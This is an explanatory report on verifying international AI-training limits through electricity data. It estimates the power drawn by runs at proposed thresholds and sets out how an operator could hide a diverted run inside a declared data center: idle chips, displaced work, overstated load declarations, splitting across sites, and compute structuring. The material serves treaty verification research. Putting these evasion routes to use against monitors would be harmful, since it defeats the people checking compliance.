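# Covert AI training hidden in commercial data-center electricity demand

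## How could a secret training run hide inside declared data centers?

An operator could break an international agreement limiting AI development by secretly training a forbidden model in a declared data center, meaning one whose existence and permitted use the operator has reported under the agreement. This tactic, called diversion, uses some of the data center's known computing capacity, so the operator doesn't need to build a secret facility. No such agreement is in force, but researchers have drafted several, and *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers working on technology that could make a slowdown possible. Electricity use is an attractive thing to check because large-scale computing requires electricity and utilities already measure it.

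### Training, inference and the units

A large AI model consists mostly of adjustable numbers called weights, and the biggest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of them. Training is the long computation that sets the weights. Chips repeatedly run data through the model, compute how far its output is from the target, and adjust the weights slightly. Developers usually train on a broad mass of data first (pre-training) and then refine the result (post-training). *Article II* of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft treaty counts any training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training, so a run that starts from an old model still falls within the definitions. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests, during which the weights stay fixed.

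The usual measure of a training run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second. An Nvidia H100, the chip that most of this literature uses as its yardstick, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second. Based on figures in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), 1,000 H100-equivalents at peak speed would need about twelve days to perform 10^24 FLOP, and 10,000 would need a little over one day. Chips run below peak speed in real training, so the actual times would be longer, perhaps double.

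Electricity has the same pair of quantities. Power is the rate of use at a given moment, usually measured in megawatts for data centers. Energy is power added up over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives a figure of 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, or about 1.3 kilowatts for each chip and its supporting equipment. A site of that size running at full power for a year would use about 1.1 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a million megawatt-hours). National statistics on data centers are reported in terawatt-hours per year, so a run that occupies many chips for a few days can draw a great deal of power and still add very little to the annual energy figure.

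### Why limit training and leave inference running

The draft agreement from Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Other drafts are looser. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found four with a stated ban, at 10^24, 10^25 and (twice) 10^27 FLOP. Thresholds of this sort have also appeared in domestic rules. A US executive order for a time required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) recall in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

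Scher and colleagues target training partly to stop a dangerous model before it exists. Once it does, anyone who has it can cause harm by running it, and governments would also have to control inference, which the group expects to be more invasive. Inference is also the part of AI that people pay for and that critical services may come to rely on, so Scher and Thiergart treat a complete shutdown as something for emergencies and transitions. They acknowledge that the size of a training run is a rough measure of danger, and probably a worsening one, because later refinement and heavy use of inference can also make a system more capable.

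Allowing inference to continue, however, leaves the chips installed, powered and connected to each other. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this drawback when they discuss how fast a country could break out of the agreement. If the world had scrapped its AI chips and the supply chain behind them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. If the chips remain, the means of violation are already in place, in data centers being used for legal work.

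### An undeclared site and a diversion

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes unauthorized data centers from unauthorized training runs inside known data centers. An agreement might forbid either, but the two have little in common for anyone working with electricity data.

An undeclared data center creates electricity demand that the declarations don't account for. A data center with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city. It needs transmission lines, which commercial satellites can photograph, and burying them would take a long construction job that satellites could photograph too. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting any facility with anomalously high consumption. For example, they propose visiting all the aluminum smelters to check that none has been secretly converted into a data center.

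An operator could register a facility with 100,000 H100-equivalents for inference, then assign 10,000 of the chips to a training job. At peak speed, those chips would pass 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day, and at half that speed in under two and a half days. All of the chips would already be on the register. The substation and cooling plant would already be in place, so satellite images would look the same as the week before. Utility records would show normal power use for a large data center.

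Whether the electricity records change depends on what the 10,000 chips would otherwise have been doing. If they would have been idle, the job adds load that a meter can register. If they would have been answering customers' requests, the operator is only redirecting power it already uses, and the total may hardly change. Consumption is anomalous only relative to what is expected, and a declared facility is already expected to use a very large amount of power.

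### Diversion as a problem of escape

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the premise that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under a control regime. Verification then involves three tasks. The first is to track newly made chips so that they all end up in monitored facilities (preventing uncontrolled acquisition). The second is to find existing chips that nobody declared (detecting hidden capacity). The third is to make sure that monitored facilities do not break the rules, for example by hiding a secret training run. Koopmanschap and Barten call this preventing escape from the control regime.

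In diversion, the chips have come through the supply chain legally and sit in a facility that inspectors could visit. Success at the other two tasks does not stop diversion, and may even concentrate the risk in declared facilities. Under the draft from Scher and colleagues, any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents must move into a monitored facility. If that rule worked perfectly, only declared facilities would have enough chips for a large covert run.

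However, the plans usually treat electricity monitoring as a search tool. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include it, and they classify it as a way to detect hidden capacity. The method they describe is to search utility records for a high, continuous load that varies little between day and night. Data centers, some factories and cryptocurrency mines have this pattern, but most commercial buildings don't, so it helps to pick out possible data centers from other customers, though less well for smaller sites. A declared data center will always test positive, whatever its chips are computing.

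Koopmanschap and Barten give electricity a second role. Their tools against escape include power measurements taken inside the facility but outside the chips, along with inspectors, cameras, mechanisms built into the chips and the rerunning of declared workloads. With all of these, they expect escape to be manageable. They think hidden capacity, rather than escape, will defeat verification as dangerous models come to need less computation, because small sites are hard to find. Inspectors can still monitor a known chip however low the threshold falls, and as a last resort they can have the whole facility's power cut.

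That ranking assumes people and instruments inside the building. For a verifier (the outside party that checks compliance) who has only electricity records, the order could easily reverse, since a hidden site must draw new power from somewhere and a diversion need not. The exception is the shutdown itself, because a facility cut off from both its main and backup power supplies is not training anything. Scher and Thiergart think a verifier could probably confirm this from the facility's power draw and knowledge of any generators on site. Once permitted inference resumes, the facility draws power again, so this method can no longer rule out training.

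### What the early proposals expected of electricity data

In 2024 Wasil and colleagues hoped to catch both kinds of violation by monitoring energy. They suggested that a government might obtain grid data by espionage or place devices to measure activity on the grid. If it could measure the energy reaching a data center with reasonable accuracy, it could convert the figure into an approximate number of FLOP. For example, an H100-equivalent running at 10^15 FLOP per second and drawing 1.3 kilowatts performs about 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP per megawatt-hour. As a precedent, they cited economists who had compared China's energy consumption with its reported growth and suspected that the growth was exaggerated.

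Even so, Wasil and colleagues expected coarse measurements to catch only large violations, and they thought that smaller ones, or unauthorized training runs, might require more precise measurements. Declared facilities pose a further problem that better precision does not solve. Converting energy use to computation gives a total for the whole building, and nearly all of that computation may be legal. To isolate a diverted share, the verifier would have to subtract the legitimate work, and only the operator knows how much of that there was. The ratio of energy to FLOP also varies, as Kimpson and colleagues have since shown. Wasil and colleagues listed two ways to evade energy monitoring, masking a data center's energy use and putting the data center inside a power plant. Both hide a site, which is unnecessary when an operator diverts computation at a declared one.

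Scher and Thiergart list two electrical methods. The first, grid analysis, involves monitoring power grids and off-grid generation for signs of large AI data centers. In the second, power accounting, inspectors compare a known facility's actual power draw with the draw expected from its declared chips. Power accounting is closer to the present problem, but it is meant to reveal undeclared chips, and a diversion uses declared ones. Scher and Thiergart also warn that the comparison becomes difficult when a facility mixes old chips with new ones, or AI chips with other kinds.

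People who generally favor tracking chips over looking for data centers point out that an operator could spread a training run over many small sites. A site with 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 megawatts, similar to 5,500 American homes, which they consider too little to be a useful clue. The work chips do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so power use is becoming less revealing. They see the supply chain as a better place to monitor, because fewer than 20 fabrication plants matter for making AI chips. These are good reasons to track chips if the worry is a secret site. However, a register of chips records only where each one is, so it would not show that chips in a declared data center had been diverted to training.

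For that reason, Scher and Thiergart treat verifying how known chips are used as a separate and difficult goal. Training and inference both consist of basic arithmetic, and an operator with a state's resources could accept training that runs 20% slower if that made it look like inference from outside. A United Nations brief (2025) is more hopeful, and says the split of computing resources between training and inference can be verified now or in the near future. The brief mentions measuring operations per second, memory and the connections between devices, all of which would have to be done inside the facility.

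Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that large-scale power data can help expose data centers that a state left out of its declarations, but reveals very little about the computations inside. They add that detailed power readings from equipment within a data center could not yet identify workloads reliably, even when the operator was not trying to disguise them. They also disagree somewhat with Scher and colleagues about how easily states would share the data. Scher and colleagues regard electricity data as less sensitive than most intelligence and so easier to share, while Harack and colleagues point out that the layout of a power grid is itself a strategic secret. Both may be right about different data, since a national total reveals little, but a state would want to protect records detailed enough to single out one facility.

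None of these proposals estimates how large a diversion would have to be to stand out in grid data, given the errors in those data and the industry's ordinary growth. If grid data are too coarse, a meter on each declared facility might make diversion detectable, but quantitative work on this question is recent. Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much hidden computation a power reading cannot rule out, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models how training and inference would appear to a verifier with a meter outside the chips.

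## How much electricity would a secret run use, compared with all data centers?

The world's data centers used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to an April 2026 estimate by the International Energy Agency (IEA). That was 17% more than in 2024, and the agency projects 950 TWh in 2030. Data centers used about 1.7% of the world's electricity in 2025, based on the global total of 28,600 TWh in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. Averaged over the year, 485 TWh equals a constant load of about 55 gigawatts (GW), or 55,000 megawatts, which is about 8 GW more than in 2024.

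Roughly half of that load is in the United States. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026), Smith, Hubbard and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. They model growth of 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, to about 234 and 302 TWh. Their central figure for 2030 is 649 TWh, within a range of 521 to 843. They calculated these totals, rather than metering them, by multiplying the estimated number of installed servers by their assumed power draw and adding cooling and other overheads. S&P Global's estimate for 2025, as reported by Canary Media, is nearly 313 TWh, a third higher than theirs.

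There are fewer public figures for China. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* (April 2025) projects that Chinese data centers will use around 175 TWh more electricity in 2030 than in 2024, a rise of roughly 170%, which implies that they used about 100 TWh in 2024. Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026) reports that China used 10,400 TWh for all purposes in 2025. The 2024 data-center estimate is around 1% of that total.

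### How much of this is AI

The IEA estimates that electricity consumption by AI-focused data centers rose 50% in 2025 and will triple by 2030, but its summary doesn't give the amount. Consumption by all data centers worldwide rose by about 70 TWh in 2025. Unless consumption by other data centers fell, AI-focused ones added at most that much. If 70 TWh was a 50% increase, they used at most about 210 TWh in 2025, or 44% of the world data-center total.

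Chip counts suggest a lower figure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, found in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* that the AI chips sold by early 2026 would draw over 10 GW on their own. Servers, networking and cooling roughly double that, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, and large AI data centers typically draw 60–80% of their capacity on average. At that rate, 20 GW of capacity would use 105–140 TWh a year. Some of the chips had not yet been installed, so actual use in 2025 was probably lower.

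Smith and colleagues assume that training used about 35% of US AI server power in 2024 and will use roughly 20% in 2030. If they are right, the permitted inference load in which an operator could hide a secret run will grow faster than the total AI load.

### From operations to megawatts

The energy a run needs is the number of operations multiplied by the energy per operation. At 1.3 kilowatts, an H100-equivalent uses 1,300 joules per second. Suppose it performs 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second, or 40% of its peak. (Chips lose the rest to moving data and waiting for one another.) Then one operation costs

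1,300 ÷ (4×10^14) = 3.25×10^-12 joules.

A run of 10^24 FLOP therefore takes 3.25×10^12 joules, or about 0.9 gigawatt-hours (GWh). Energy use is proportional to compute, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 90 GWh, and one of 10^27 FLOP takes about 0.9 terawatt-hours (TWh).

Power also depends on how soon the operator wants to finish. Over 90 days (2,160 hours), a 10^26 FLOP run draws 42 megawatts (MW) on average and occupies about 32,000 H100-equivalents. The same run draws 125 MW if it finishes in 30 days and about 10 MW if it takes a year. It uses 90 GWh in every case, so running it more slowly lowers the power draw but not the amount it adds to annual electricity use.

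### Runs at the proposed limits

Koopmanschap and Barten found a stated ban in the draft from Scher and colleagues and in three other proposals: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025) and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre (2025). The table below applies the calculation above to each size, assuming a 90-day run. The last two columns compare the run's energy with data-center consumption for all of 2025, using 485 TWh for the world and 234 TWh for the United States.

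| Size of run (FLOP) | Who proposes a ban at this size | Energy | Average power | H100-equivalents | Share of world use | Share of US use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | 0.9 GWh | 0.42 MW | 320 | 0.0002% | 0.0004% |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 9 GWh | 4.2 MW | 3,200 | 0.002% | 0.004% |
| 10^26 | Nobody | 90 GWh | 42 MW | 32,000 | 0.02% | 0.04% |
| 10^27 | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 900 GWh | 420 MW | 320,000 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

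Even the largest run in the table would add only a fifth of a percent to the world total. The runs are also small compared with growth in demand. Data centers added 8 GW in 2025, or about 22 MW per day, so the whole load of a 10^26 run equals two days of ordinary growth, and that of a 10^27 run equals about 19 days.

An operator can also violate most of these agreements with a run well below the outright ban. Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would require a license from 10^25 FLOP, and an unlicensed run of that size would draw 4 MW, compared with 420 MW for a run at the ban threshold. Scher and colleagues would ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP. This limit matters because an operator who cheats would probably start from an existing model. A run of 10^23 FLOP needs about 90 MWh, which over 90 days is 42 kW, drawn by 32 H100-equivalents.

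Two of the proposals also ban computing above a certain speed, and these limits can be converted to power without assuming how long a run lasts. Miotti and colleagues set the maximum at 10^19 FLOP per second. At 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, that is 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 13 MW. Aguirre's maximum is 10^20, or 130 MW. With chips working at 40% of peak, a cluster at the lower limit would need about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, and one at the higher limit over nine months. A speed limit would make very large runs slow if the operator obeyed it and did not combine clusters. It would do little to hinder a run of 10^24 FLOP, which even the slower cluster could finish in about three days.

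### Newer chips and better algorithms

The 1.3-kilowatt figure comes from the H100, and newer hardware needs less power for the same computing capacity. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Memphis, has 946 MW of IT power (the power for computing equipment, without cooling) and the equivalent of 1,112,000 H100s, or 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, needs 0.81 kilowatts. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, needs about 1.27, so the saving depends on which company's chips a site uses. Total facility capacity is about 30% above IT capacity across the 96 sites that Epoch AI covers, which brings the more efficient sites to roughly 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

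OpenAI's fleet shows the same trend. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, the company had about 0.2 GW and 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, and 1.9 GW and 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Power per H100-equivalent therefore fell from about 1.9 kilowatts to 1.1, an improvement of around 1.7 times in two years. That is much slower than the 1.6 times per year for chips alone, perhaps because the fleet still includes older chips.

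The number format matters more, because chips can work faster on numbers stored with fewer bits. The peak of 10^15 FLOP per second is for 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI defines an H100-equivalent by its 8-bit peak, 1.979×10^15 FLOP per second, and believes most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers. At 40% of this higher peak, each H100-equivalent would deliver about 7.9×10^14 useful FLOP per second. If each chip also drew 1.1 kilowatts, a 10^26 FLOP run would use 39 GWh and average 18 MW over 90 days, less than half the figures in the table. Whether a covert run would reach 40% in 8-bit arithmetic is uncertain, so 18 MW is best treated as a plausible low estimate.

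Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given capability, but not the energy used per operation. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that any limit would have to fall over time to keep covering the same dangerous models, though they don't estimate how quickly. Each tenfold reduction in operations moves the run of concern up one row of the table. One such reduction, combined with the efficient chips and 8-bit arithmetic, would cut the 42 MW run to about 1.8 MW. The IEA finds that software and hardware improvements have together cut the energy used per AI task at least tenfold each year recently, but that figure is for the use of finished models and may not apply to training.

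### The largest sites and the runs they could hold

The size of existing data centers limits how large a run a company could do in one place. New Carlisle has the most IT power, at 1,037 MW, and Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity. With cooling, Colossus 2 probably needs about 1.3 GW at full load. If SpaceXAI gave the whole site to one job for 90 days, at 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second per H100-equivalent, the run would reach about 3.5×10^27 FLOP. At that rate, the site could pass 10^27 FLOP in 26 days, 10^26 in under three days, and the 10^24 limit in less than 40 minutes. Eight-bit arithmetic might double the 90-day total.

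Actual training runs may be much smaller than this, because companies also use these sites for experiments and for serving customers, and the buildings on a campus are not always networked together. But a developer might link several sites for one run. The power estimates are also uncertain. Epoch AI bases them largely on permits, company statements and satellite images of cooling equipment, and expects its figure for a site's IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

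A training run that was large a few years ago would now use only a small share of a major AI company's computing capacity. Epoch AI calculates that a company with one million H100-equivalents could do dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at the same time. Each would take up at most 2 or 3% of the fleet OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 3% of Colossus 2's capacity.

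### How many chips there are, and who has them

Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI for a world stock of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, almost certainly measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25% of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The number of physical chips could be quite different. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents, while an entry for early 2022 in Epoch AI's *AI chip production* converts 147,645 of Nvidia's older A100s into only 46,554. Anyone checking a declared inventory against these estimates would first have to convert it to H100-equivalents.

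Of the 20.2 million, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to a particular company, attributed 1.12 million to China as a group, and left 3.36 million with other owners, some of them unknown. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing only 15% of the stock. Its coverage has since risen to 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of December 3, 2026 (90% confidence interval 30% to 79%). Much of the remainder may be in data centers below 100 MW, which get less news coverage and are harder to spot.

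A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 0.16% of a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, far less than the error in the count. A 10^27 FLOP run in China would need 320,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of the 1.12 million attributed to Chinese owners, and its 0.9 TWh would be nearly 1% of the country's data-center consumption in 2024. Such a run would force a Chinese operator to take a lot of capacity away from other work. However, the 1.12 million total excludes smuggled chips and computing rented abroad. A 10^25 FLOP run would need only 0.3% of that total.

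Knowing who owns a chip also reveals little about how it is used. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, and most of them rent part of it to others. They use their chips to serve cloud customers, train and run their own models, and support products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calls the ranking of these uses by size "quite unclear". Even at sites it has mapped in detail, Epoch AI sometimes can't tell which company is using the chips, or how many of them.

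## Where would the power for a diverted run come from?

When a verifier meters a declared campus, a diverted run shows up only as a difference between the measured load and the load the verifier expects from earlier readings or the operator's description of its work. Using idle chips for the run raises the load, while taking chips from declared work changes it only by the difference in power between the old job and the new one. The operator may also have overstated from the start how much power its declared work would need. The run can then use the excess without causing a later change for the verifier to notice.

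*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) would have inspectors check that declared jobs are genuine and that the computing they require matches a total estimated with sensors such as power meters. If a diverted run uses idle chips, the estimated total will be higher than the declared jobs require. If it displaces other work, the total will be roughly right, but some declared jobs will not have run. If the operator overstates its declared work to cover the run, the total will match, but the list of jobs will be false.

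### A 500-megawatt campus

At 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, a campus drawing 500 MW holds about 385,000 of them. Suppose the operator diverts a tenth, or 38,500 chips drawing 50 MW. At 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second each, over 90 days (7.8×10^6 seconds), they perform

38,500 × 4×10^14 × 7.8×10^6 ≈ 1.2×10^26 FLOP

and use 108 GWh. That is 120 times the limit in the draft agreement from Scher and colleagues.

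To find the change in load, one needs to know what the chips drew before. *Grid Integration of Gigawatt-Scale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage* (2026) models a group of AI chips with a straight line between idle and peak power:

P = P_idle + (P_peak − P_idle) × s

Here s is the level of activity, from 0 to 1, and in this example 1 means a chip fully occupied by training. The model leaves out complete shutdown because memory, voltage regulators and network links stay on in real clusters. Smith and colleagues assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power. If the same ratio holds for all 50 MW of the diverted tenth, including cooling, that tenth draws 10 MW when idle.

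If the other nine tenths of the campus is busy with declared work, it draws 450 MW. The last tenth, idling at 20% of its rated power, brings the total to 460 MW. The secret run raises that to 500 MW, an increase of 40 MW, or almost 9%. Over 90 days the meter registers 86 GWh of extra energy, less than the run's 108 GWh, because the idle chips would have used the rest anyway. Idle power is uncertain, however. Industry experts told Smith and colleagues that it could be as high as 50% of rated power in commercial AI data centers, where operators keep servers in a more active state so that they respond quickly, although a hardware architect at a chip manufacturer supported the 20% figure. At 50%, the run would raise the campus's draw by only 25 MW, from 475 to 500 MW.

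If the tenth was already busy, the change in load depends on the job that was displaced. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta data center with 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and reports that pre-training is the most power-intensive work for a cluster. Replacing inference with training should therefore raise the load somewhat. If the displaced job drew 45 MW (an illustrative figure), the campus load would rise from 495 to 500 MW, or 1%. If the displaced job was a permitted training run, the load could stay the same or fall slightly.

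The operator could overstate its declaration by saying, before the first meter reading, that declared work will occupy every chip and draw 500 MW. Customers actually need only nine tenths of the chips, and the site would draw 460 MW without the secret run. The secret run uses the remaining tenth from the first day, so the meter reads 500 MW throughout. The run adds 40 MW, as in the idle-chip case, but the verifier has no lower reading for comparison.

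| Case | Load without the run | Load the verifier expects | Load with the run | Difference the verifier finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle chips put to work | 460 MW | 460 MW | 500 MW | +40 MW |
| Declared work displaced | 495 MW | 495 MW | 500 MW | +5 MW |
| Expected load overstated | 460 MW | 500 MW | 500 MW | 0 |

The table leaves out the cost of displacing declared work. The campus's load stays nearly flat only if the operator gives up that work. If other chips on the campus have spare time and take over the displaced requests, the campus does all of its old work plus the new run, and its load rises by the full 40 MW in the straight-line model. If another site takes over the requests, that site's load rises. Giving up the work would forfeit 83 million chip-hours, worth about $125 million to $250 million at the $1.50 to $3.00 per hour that Denain and Wu (2026) assume for comparable Nvidia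 chips in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. A company would notice that loss, and its customers might too, but a government that wanted the model badly enough could afford it.

### How much capacity is spare

Data centers draw far less power than their grid connections allow. Smith and colleagues estimate that they use around 50% of their connection capacity on average, though they say usage is poorly documented. They attribute the gap to redundancy and maintenance needs. Figures from the utility Dominion Energy, whose Virginia territory includes the world's largest data-center market, are similar. *Data Center Forecasting* (Blackwell, 2025) gives a forecast demand of about 4.1 GW for 2025, compared with roughly 8.9 GW under electric service agreements.

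The best metered evidence comes from Texas. In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues analyzed load readings from 54 sites for the state's main grid operator. Among sites with at least four and a half years of readings, peak load leveled off at 40–50% of the authorized connection after about two years. The average daily figure was around 20% for most of the first three years, then rose gradually to 30%. These figures may be too low for a new AI campus, because these sites went into service before the current wave of AI clusters and the full sample of 54 included 13 cryptocurrency mines and only six AI data centers.

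Most of this gap between contracted and actual load is useless for a secret run, because there may be no chips to use the power. Blackwell notes that data centers prefer to have electrical infrastructure installed before it is needed, and that companies that rent out space may take five to seven years to reach full load. But the gap makes the contract a poor guide to expected load. If a campus drew 500 MW but had a contract for 1,000 MW, a verifier who relied on the contract would not be surprised by any reading up to 1,000 MW.

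Meta's site has much less spare power. Ardestani and colleagues say that power is now scarcer than chips, so the company tries to get as much computing as it can from a fixed supply. Uneven placement of equipment still left 5–10% of the power capacity stranded at switchboards where it couldn't be used. Engineers recovered a little of this by raising each chip's power limit from 960 to 1,020 watts, which improved performance by 2–3%.

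An expected load can easily be too high. In Meta's planning figures, the maximum draws of all the components in a rack of 36 GB200 chips add up to 72 kilowatts, but Meta budgeted 49 kilowatts because the components don't all peak together. An operator could declare the higher figure and overstate its load by almost half without misreporting any component. A verifier could not easily calculate the right figure, because estimating a job's power draw from its description and the cluster's specifications is on Baker and colleagues' list of open research problems.

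The spare capacity that matters for a covert run is installed chips that are not busy. Smith and colleagues assume that AI training servers run at 80% of their maximum computing level on average, and that inference servers reach only 20% by 2030. They lowered the inference figure from 40% in their previous edition after experts explained that companies install enough servers to handle peaks in user requests and leave them lightly used at other times. They found no measurements that could confirm either number.

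If the lower figure is right, an inference campus has a lot of spare computing capacity. In the straight-line model with 20% idle power, a campus that would draw 500 MW at full activity draws only 180 MW at 20% utilization. Outside the busiest periods, it could take on the 50 MW run and still serve every customer. But the run would raise its load to 220 MW. That 22% increase is much larger than the same run would cause on a busy campus, so the run would stand out more against the campus's normal load.

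That conclusion weakens if waiting chips use a lot of power, and measurements suggest they may. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) recorded the power of 756 Nvidia chips in a university cluster every second for 31 days. An L40S chip drew about 35 watts with no program loaded and about 110 watts with a program loaded but idle. Inference servers spend much of their time in this second state, since a model has to stay loaded to answer the next request. Long-running inference jobs in the cluster used 48% of their energy while waiting. When the researchers replayed request patterns derived from OpenAI, Qwen and Azure services on their own chips, waiting accounted for 7% to 65% of the energy.

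The replays used one small model on one type of chip, so they don't establish a typical figure for commercial services. Still, if idle power is 50% of peak rather than 20%, the same inference campus draws 300 MW before the run and 325 MW during it, an increase of 8% instead of 22%. Across the university cluster, the chips used 41.6% of the energy they would have used at their rated power. A verifier who took that as the share of time they were busy would overestimate it, because the chips also used energy while waiting.

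The size of daily swings is less clear. Blackwell gives a load factor of about 90% for data centers in Dominion's territory, meaning that average load is about 90% of peak, which suggests fairly flat demand. But that figure covers the whole industry, and a single inference site with the peaks that Smith and colleagues describe could vary much more. At a site with large daily swings, a run on chips that customers leave idle overnight would raise the nightly minimum even if the daily peak did not change. That rise could be visible in hourly readings but not in an annual total.

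### The work a run could displace

AI companies still spend more of their computing budgets on research and development than on running models for customers (inference). Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, a split of about 60 to 40. It estimates that 40% of OpenAI's computing went to inference around the same time. The Chinese company MiniMax spent $142 million on research computing and $38 million on inference in the first three quarters of 2025, and its competitor Z.ai spent $183 million and $9 million in the first half of the year. Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, but there is no comparable split for that year.

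AI companies spend a minority of their research computing budgets on the runs that produce finished models. Denain and Wu found that these final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and 22.6% of MiniMax's and 12.3% of Z.ai's over roughly the following year. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. If OpenAI's 2024 ratio still held in 2025, experiments and related work would have used more than half of its total computing.

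How much of this work would remain depends on the agreement. The limits that Scher and colleagues propose would let a company keep running many small experiments, which are an awkward baseline for a verifier. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less fully than final runs do, because of waits between jobs, failures and debugging. Their power draw should therefore be lower and more irregular. A large run that replaced them would probably raise the average load and make it steadier, but so might an innocent change such as better scheduling.

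A ban on large runs would free chips too. A company that used 10% of its computing for final runs before the agreement would have that 10% available afterward, the same share that is diverted in the 500 MW example. If the company reassigned the chips to inference, a secret run would have to displace paying work. If it found no customers for them, the load should fall when the agreement took effect. A verifier with readings from before that date could check for the drop, which is a good reason to start metering early.

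Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Other users may partly explain why Smith and colleagues assume a smaller share for training than these companies' budgets would suggest. At a site with many customers, the expected load is the sum of forecasts from companies that may not know their own demand for the next quarter.

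### Several sites and several accounts

Suppose the operator spreads the same run equally over ten 500 MW campuses, using idle chips. Each campus supplies 3,850 chips, and its load rises by 4 MW, or 0.8%. The total increase is still 40 MW if the chips work equally well when spread out. A verifier with meters at all ten sites could add up the readings, but would be looking for 40 MW in a combined load of 5,000 MW. A verifier with meters at only some of the sites would find only part of the increase.

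Distance makes training harder because the chips have to keep exchanging results. In a large run, several groups of chips usually each hold a copy of the model, process different data and combine their updates after every step. Each exchange is about as large as the model, or about 2 terabytes per step for a model with a trillion two-byte weights. The other groups also have to wait for the slowest one, as Ardestani and colleagues found within Meta's cluster. If slow links left the chips doing 20% less useful work per hour, the operator would need a quarter more chip-hours for the same run, and up to a quarter more energy.

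Researchers have reduced the amount of communication by letting each group train alone for many steps before it shares an update. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) cites experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which this method matched the performance of standard training with around 500 times less communication. The experiments used models with only 100 million to 1 billion weights, on four servers with eight H100s each. With that reduction, the average in the trillion-weight example would fall to 4 gigabytes per step. The results are at least two years old, and the field has changed quickly, so they are better read as proof that the method works on a small scale than as a limit on what an operator could do in late 2026.

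Seferis and Fist focus mainly on "compute structuring", in which a developer divides or modifies a job to stay under a reporting limit. They compare it to splitting a bank transfer to avoid reports meant to catch money laundering. A developer might run the parts one after another, each continuing from the weights the last one produced, or run them at the same time in different accounts or with different cloud providers. It might also try to make training resemble other work. None of this changes how much electricity the computation needs. If 20 accounts share the 50 MW run on one campus, the facility meter reads the same as it would for one account.

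The detection method in the paper uses cloud providers' records instead. Providers already know who their customers are and log how many chips each one rents, for how long, and how much network traffic and energy they use. A program would mark a job as possible training if its total operations, its operations per second or the bandwidth between its servers exceeded a threshold. It would then add up the operations in a customer's marked jobs, both those run in sequence and those run in parallel while exchanging a lot of data. Inspectors would examine the jobs more closely if the total exceeded the legal limit or the combined speed was high enough. Providers would share reports through a central body so that jobs at different companies could be added together.

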